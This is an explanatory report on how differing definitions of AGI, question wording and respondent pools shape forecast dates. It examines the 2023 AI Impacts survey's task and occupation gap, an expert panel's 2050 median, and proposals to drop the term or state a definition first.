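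OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Its clearest gain is in reliability, since it answered more consistently than GPT-6 Astra in the test by Kelly and colleagues. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neither result changes a "not met" in the table to "met". Greater reliability could matter a lot for the work-based criteria, but testing this would require giving the newer models whole jobs.

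## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

GPT-6 Astra met one definition of AGI and fell well short of others, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive should also depend on the definition. Published dates range from 2027 to the next century, but they come from different people answering differently worded questions in different years. Each of these differences can move a date by a decade or more, even when the definition stays the same.

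### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

The clearest evidence comes from an October 2023 survey that randomly assigned AI researchers one of two definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey and offered each participant $50, reports that this was 15% of the researchers with working email addresses (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

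One group of 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and at lower cost than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

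The definitions of HLMI and full automation are almost the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. Yet the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later. Earlier surveys also found a large gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND treat the gap as a difference between stages, writing that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's wording contradicts this, because respondents were told to estimate when machines could be built, without considering adoption. If machines could do every job but nobody had bought any, labor would already be "fully automated" in the survey's sense. The trade publication PYMNTS made a similar mistake in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence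 Could Arrive by 2047*, which described a long lag between feasibility and "societal transformation".

Misreading 2116 as a deployment date could lead governments to expect about 70 years between when machines can do every job and when they actually do. The survey provides no evidence for such a delay.

In discussing the gap, RAND's report also misdefines HLMI as AI that does most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. That much easier condition comes from an older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025), which questioned several groups in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most cited people in the field. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050. A decade later, a different set of researchers gave about the same date for machines that could do everything better and more cheaply. Researchers may have become more optimistic, or they may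 pay less attention to a definition's details than its authors hope.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap, but say that it would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. The FAOL group first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be replaced. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may notice obstacles that someone asked about "every task" might not think of.

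The 2116 date is not necessarily the better forecast, because concentrating on the hardest case can make people too pessimistic. For a third method in the same survey, researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. But this method covers one area at a time, and a person's own specialty may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

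A newer wave of the survey might show whether the gap persists. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 post about the survey's methods, Grace said that results from a 2024 survey were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. The 2023 figures are therefore still the latest from this series, and they predate most of the models that people have called AGI.

### When one test guarantees another

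If any AI that meets test A must also meet test B, a consistent forecast can't make A more likely than B by any date. Every future in which AI meets A by 2040, for example, is also one in which it meets B by 2040. The median date for A therefore can't be earlier than the median date for B.

The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task (HLMI) by 2047. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the median forecast for full automation should be 2047 or earlier. But Adamczewski (2024) calculates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the researchers' answers put the chance of full automation at only 20% by 2051.

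Averaging individual probabilities into the survey's overall forecast can't explain this, because if each person's probabilities obeyed the rule, the averages would too. The gap of 30 percentage points is also very unlikely to come from differences between the people in the two groups, because the groups were large and AI Impacts assigned people to them at random.

One difference in wording could in principle reconcile the answers. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the other group could allow for events such as a world war. But if HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047 without a disruption, the chance of full automation by then must be at least half the chance of no disruption. For the chance of full automation to be below 20%, the researchers would have to think a major disruption to science by 2047 was more than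 60% likely.

The survey's respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves, because each person answered only one of the two questions. Someone asked both might have noticed the inconsistency.

The rule applies only where passing one test guarantees passing the other, and many definitions of AGI aren't related in this way. An AI might be able to take over the world without being able to do every office job, or the other way round, so a forecaster can predict that either ability will come first without contradiction.

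A weaker version of the rule applies when passing one test makes passing another very likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2035, and a 90% chance that, if so, it will also be able to do most office work by then. The forecaster must give at least a 54% chance (60% × 90%) that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035. If the forecaster gives 30% instead, the three numbers are inconsistent and at least one has to change.

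### Same definition, different dates

Even when the definition stays the same, the form of the answer affects the date. In the 2023 survey, half of the people gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the others gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

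A single date can also hide how much people disagree. Adamczewski found that many respondents thought full automation by 2100 was almost impossible, while many others thought it nearly certain. The 2116 median falls between these two groups and describes neither well. Some respondents also entered enormous numbers, so among those who estimated when full automation would have a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years but the mean was about 784,000 years.

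Adamczewski would combine the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He proposes this partly because separate results let people choose the one they prefer, and he finds that the HLMI date has been reported much more widely. He is only moderately confident in this proposal. If the two questions describe the same event, combining the answers is reasonable, and the range of dates is more informative than either median. But 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and different wording might have produced a different date.

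Who answers the question matters as much as its format. AI Digest used almost the same definition of HLMI in a survey around the start of 2025. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers' median. AI Digest recruited mainly through its AI newsletter and posts on X, and most respondents who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

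*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked a similar community, attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential risk, when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The question copied the AI Impacts survey's instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and included manual jobs. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033, 83 years before the researchers' date for full automation.

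In the comments on that survey, one reader suggested that replacing "all" jobs with a more practical 90% had greatly reduced people's uncertainty. Another thought the difference came mainly from who had answered. The AI Digest survey supports the second explanation, because its respondents gave an even earlier date for machines that could do every task. People who expect AI to be dangerous soon are also more likely to work on AI safety and attend such a summit, so its attendees don't represent experts in general.

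The effects that these surveys allow us to compare are of very different sizes.

| What changes | What stays about the same | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | What machines must be able to do | 69 years later |
| Asking for probabilities instead of dates | Definition and type of respondent | 17 years later |
| Asking AI Digest's readers instead of AI researchers | Definition | 17 years earlier |
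| Asking researchers in 2023 instead of 2022 | Definition and type of respondent | 13 years earlier |
| Leaving out physical jobs | One safety leader's other beliefs | 1–3 years earlier |

Only the last row changes what AI has to be able to do, and it has the smallest effect. That effect is one person's estimate, and someone who expects robots to take decades would give a much larger one. But the other rows have larger effects without changing what AI has to be able to do, so a gap between two forecasts may not come from their definitions.

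### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel used a more detailed definition, based on outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the panel's median date was 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, so it looks earlier than their overall view. They gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050 and three-quarters by 2065. That means a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. If the chance rises steadily in between, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This conversion is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another, but 2057 is a fairer figure than 2050 to compare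 with the researchers' 2047.

The panel's later date is odd, because its definition is mostly easier to meet. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work, and it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Its definition has two extra requirements, a product on the market and a majority vote, but these would have to add many years to explain the difference. More likely, the two groups have different expectations about AI, or one of them didn't take its definition literally.

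A footnote to the institute's post gives another definition, the first year a commercial AI "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This sets a higher human standard, the top performance rather than the 90th percentile, but it doesn't mention cost or require success in every occupation. Anyone who combines the footnote's definition with the main text's date may be quoting a forecast the panel never made.

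Using a vote to settle the question can also confuse readers about what the numbers mean. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" believes there is no chance that a majority will, which is very different from a 23% chance.

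Some of the panel's forecasts about particular abilities have already proved too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the questions soon after the survey closed. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts gave only about a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof concerning one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

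These errors suggest that 2050 may be too late, but they don't show by how much. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, whereas the panel's definition requires it to do well in every office occupation.

### Fifteen forecasters on one chart

The main forecasts look less orderly when their definitions and dates stand next to each other.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Stage | When they made it | Median |
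|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Capability | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Other researchers in the same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Capability | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents (Epoch AI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Capability | About the start of 2025 | 2030 |
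| AI safety leaders | AI can fully automate over 90% of roles | Capability | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AI on the market can do 90% of non-physical tasks in every office occupation | Capability, plus availability | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens |
| Metaculus | One system completes the "general AI" checklist | Capability | October 2026 | November 2030 |
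| Ajeya Cotra | AI could keep itself running and multiplying without people | Deployment | January 2026 | Before 2036 |
| Economists | The American economy grows by 10% a year | Transformation | October 2025–February 2026 | Not by 2049 (median forecast of 2.5% growth) |

Forecast dates follow the type of forecaster more closely than the definition. People involved in AI safety and forecasting websites mostly give dates in the 2030s or earlier, while academic researchers and economists expect slower change. Cotra expects AI to be self-sufficient, with its own mines and chip factories, more than a decade before the median expert on the panel expects it to master office work, even though self-sufficiency is the harder test.

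A FutureSearch chart compares fifteen forecasters' predictions of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better and more cheaply than people. The forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Metaculus community. The chart includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise predictions, but some of those predictions fit the shared definition poorly.

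The Metaculus checklist, for example, requires a robot to build a model car but has no cost requirement. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, according to Toner's list of definitions. A system could meet that definition and still be too expensive to replace office workers. When two forecasters are five years apart on the chart, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about AI or are forecasting different things.

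The chart is better evidence of how opinion has changed. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. As long as each person keeps to one definition, the direction of the change is informative even if the dates aren't comparable. But some forecasters change their milestones. Kokotajlo's group, for example, has switched from the "superhuman coder" to the "automated coder", so comparing its older and newer forecasts requires the same care as comparing forecasts from two different people.

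Policymakers can also be given forecast dates without a definition of AGI. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. The respondents were national security practitioners and policymakers, and *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) gives their number as 111. A minister who sees only "AGI by 2032" could reasonably take that to mean a better chatbot, the end of office work or a threat to the state.

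### Capability in 2030, deployment in 2045

Two forecasts that refer to different stages can look contradictory and still express the same beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI able to do most office work is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and that companies are then equally likely to need 5, 15 or 25 years to hand over half of the work. The delay doesn't depend on when the AI arrives, so there are nine equally likely combinations.

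| AI can do the work in | Half handed over after 5 years | After 15 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2033 | 2043 | 2053 |
| 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| 2040 | 2045 | 2055 | 2065 |

The median date for capability is 2030. The nine dates for deployment, in order, are 2033, 2035, 2043, 2045, 2045, 2053, 2055, 2055 and 2065, so the median is 2045. If this forecaster told one newspaper "AGI by 2030" and another "no AGI before 2045", they would be honestly reporting a median each time, but readers would think the statements came from two forecasters who disagreed.

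A technologist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may agree completely, if the technologist means the year AI will be able to do the work and the economist means the year companies will have handed over half of it. To find out, someone has to ask each of them for a date under the other's definition. If the technologist expects companies to hand over half of the work by 2033, they disagree about adoption. If the economist doubts that AI will be able to do the work before 2044, they disagree about the technology, and better evidence about adoption won't settle it.

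This explanation applies only when the questions refer to different stages. If RAND's reading of the 2023 survey were correct, the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 would refer to different stages and would not conflict, but both groups were forecasting capability.

### Disagreement that a definition can't remove

People who share a definition still disagree, and Sarma and colleagues trace this to three questions: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up its own development. They also mention a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

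In an example from Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, could expect similar progress on AI benchmarks. They disagree about what high scores would mean, with Lifland treating benchmarks as a better guide to progress towards human-level AI than Erdil does. Neither a shared definition of AGI nor next year's scores would settle this disagreement.

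The AI Digest survey results fit this explanation. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in predicting AI progress during 2025 as those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy gave little reason to trust either group's long-term date. Respondents overall predicted several benchmark scores well. For example, they expected a best result of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Even those who thought AI would soon surpass everyone at everything underestimated this revenue.

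Definitions affect what people decide to do. Sarma and colleagues reported that in policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare. Because the finding combines both factors, it doesn't show how much the definition mattered on its own. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an official who defines AGI by its effects on employment will usually expect to have more time than one who defines it by what a laboratory can build.

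Sarma and colleagues would tie each policy to the stage that matters to it. Governments should update security measures as new capabilities appear, because these can be dangerous long before they are widely used. They can adjust labour and education policy more slowly, as the economy changes. A government that did this would not need to decide on one date for AGI.

### Dropping the word or defining it first

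Toner would go further and stop using the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the word was good enough to indicate a general direction. Today's systems meet some definitions and not others, so people have different things in mind when they use the word, while believing that they agree. She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways.

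In her view, people mainly use "AGI" to say either that some development will change everything or that AI still has a long way to go. For the first purpose, she recommends naming the development and explaining why it matters. Examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses; self-sufficient AI; and AI that deserves moral consideration. For the second, she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough away to be useful.

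Concrete milestones make misunderstandings less likely, and some can be scored. But they still need thresholds, as the competing measures of automated AI research show. One of Toner's readers thinks the meaning of "superintelligence" is already being stretched, as happened with "AGI", because some people benefit from stretching such words. Dropping "AGI" also doesn't help people who have to interpret it in an existing law, company charter or survey.

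Another remedy is to agree on one score, such as the percentage that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate from ten mental abilities. This would make forecasts easy to compare, and anyone could see whether a system had reached the threshold. However, the main definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, argues that DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability test and Chollet's measure of learning efficiency are three separate quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. An average of them would therefore mean little. A shared score is useful for tracking whatever it measures, but a government worried about unemployment would still need another one.

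Aguilera Briones instead proposes a procedure for judging a claim that AGI has arrived. Whoever has to act on the claim, such as a regulator, first chooses a definition and spells out its hidden assumptions about which humans, tasks and conditions count. The next steps are to rate definitions on five criteria for how well they can settle such a claim, and then to establish who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change the definition. A company can profit from its own definition without the definition being wrong, but a regulator would have good reason to want someone else to certify the result.

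The paper tries this out on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Type of definition | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of capability, such as DeepMind's | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
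| The view that "AGI" has no testable meaning | No verdict |

The claim sounds convincing because it uses a demanding comparison, a "well-educated adult", but sets a low threshold, "many" tasks. The ten-ability definition uses the same comparison but requires AI to match that adult in all ten abilities. The verdicts rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to the newest models. Working alone, Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and applied the procedure, and says other people need to test whether they would reach the same results.

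Stating the definition first is the most useful of these remedies because it works for charters, laws and forecasts alike, and nobody has to agree on which definition is best. But it isn't enough. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts defined both terms carefully, and the answers were still 69 years apart. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different respondents so that it can detect framing effects. It could keep that design and still ask some people both questions at the end. Anyone who had answered 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations would then have to change one of the dates or explain which occupation would remain once machines could do every task.
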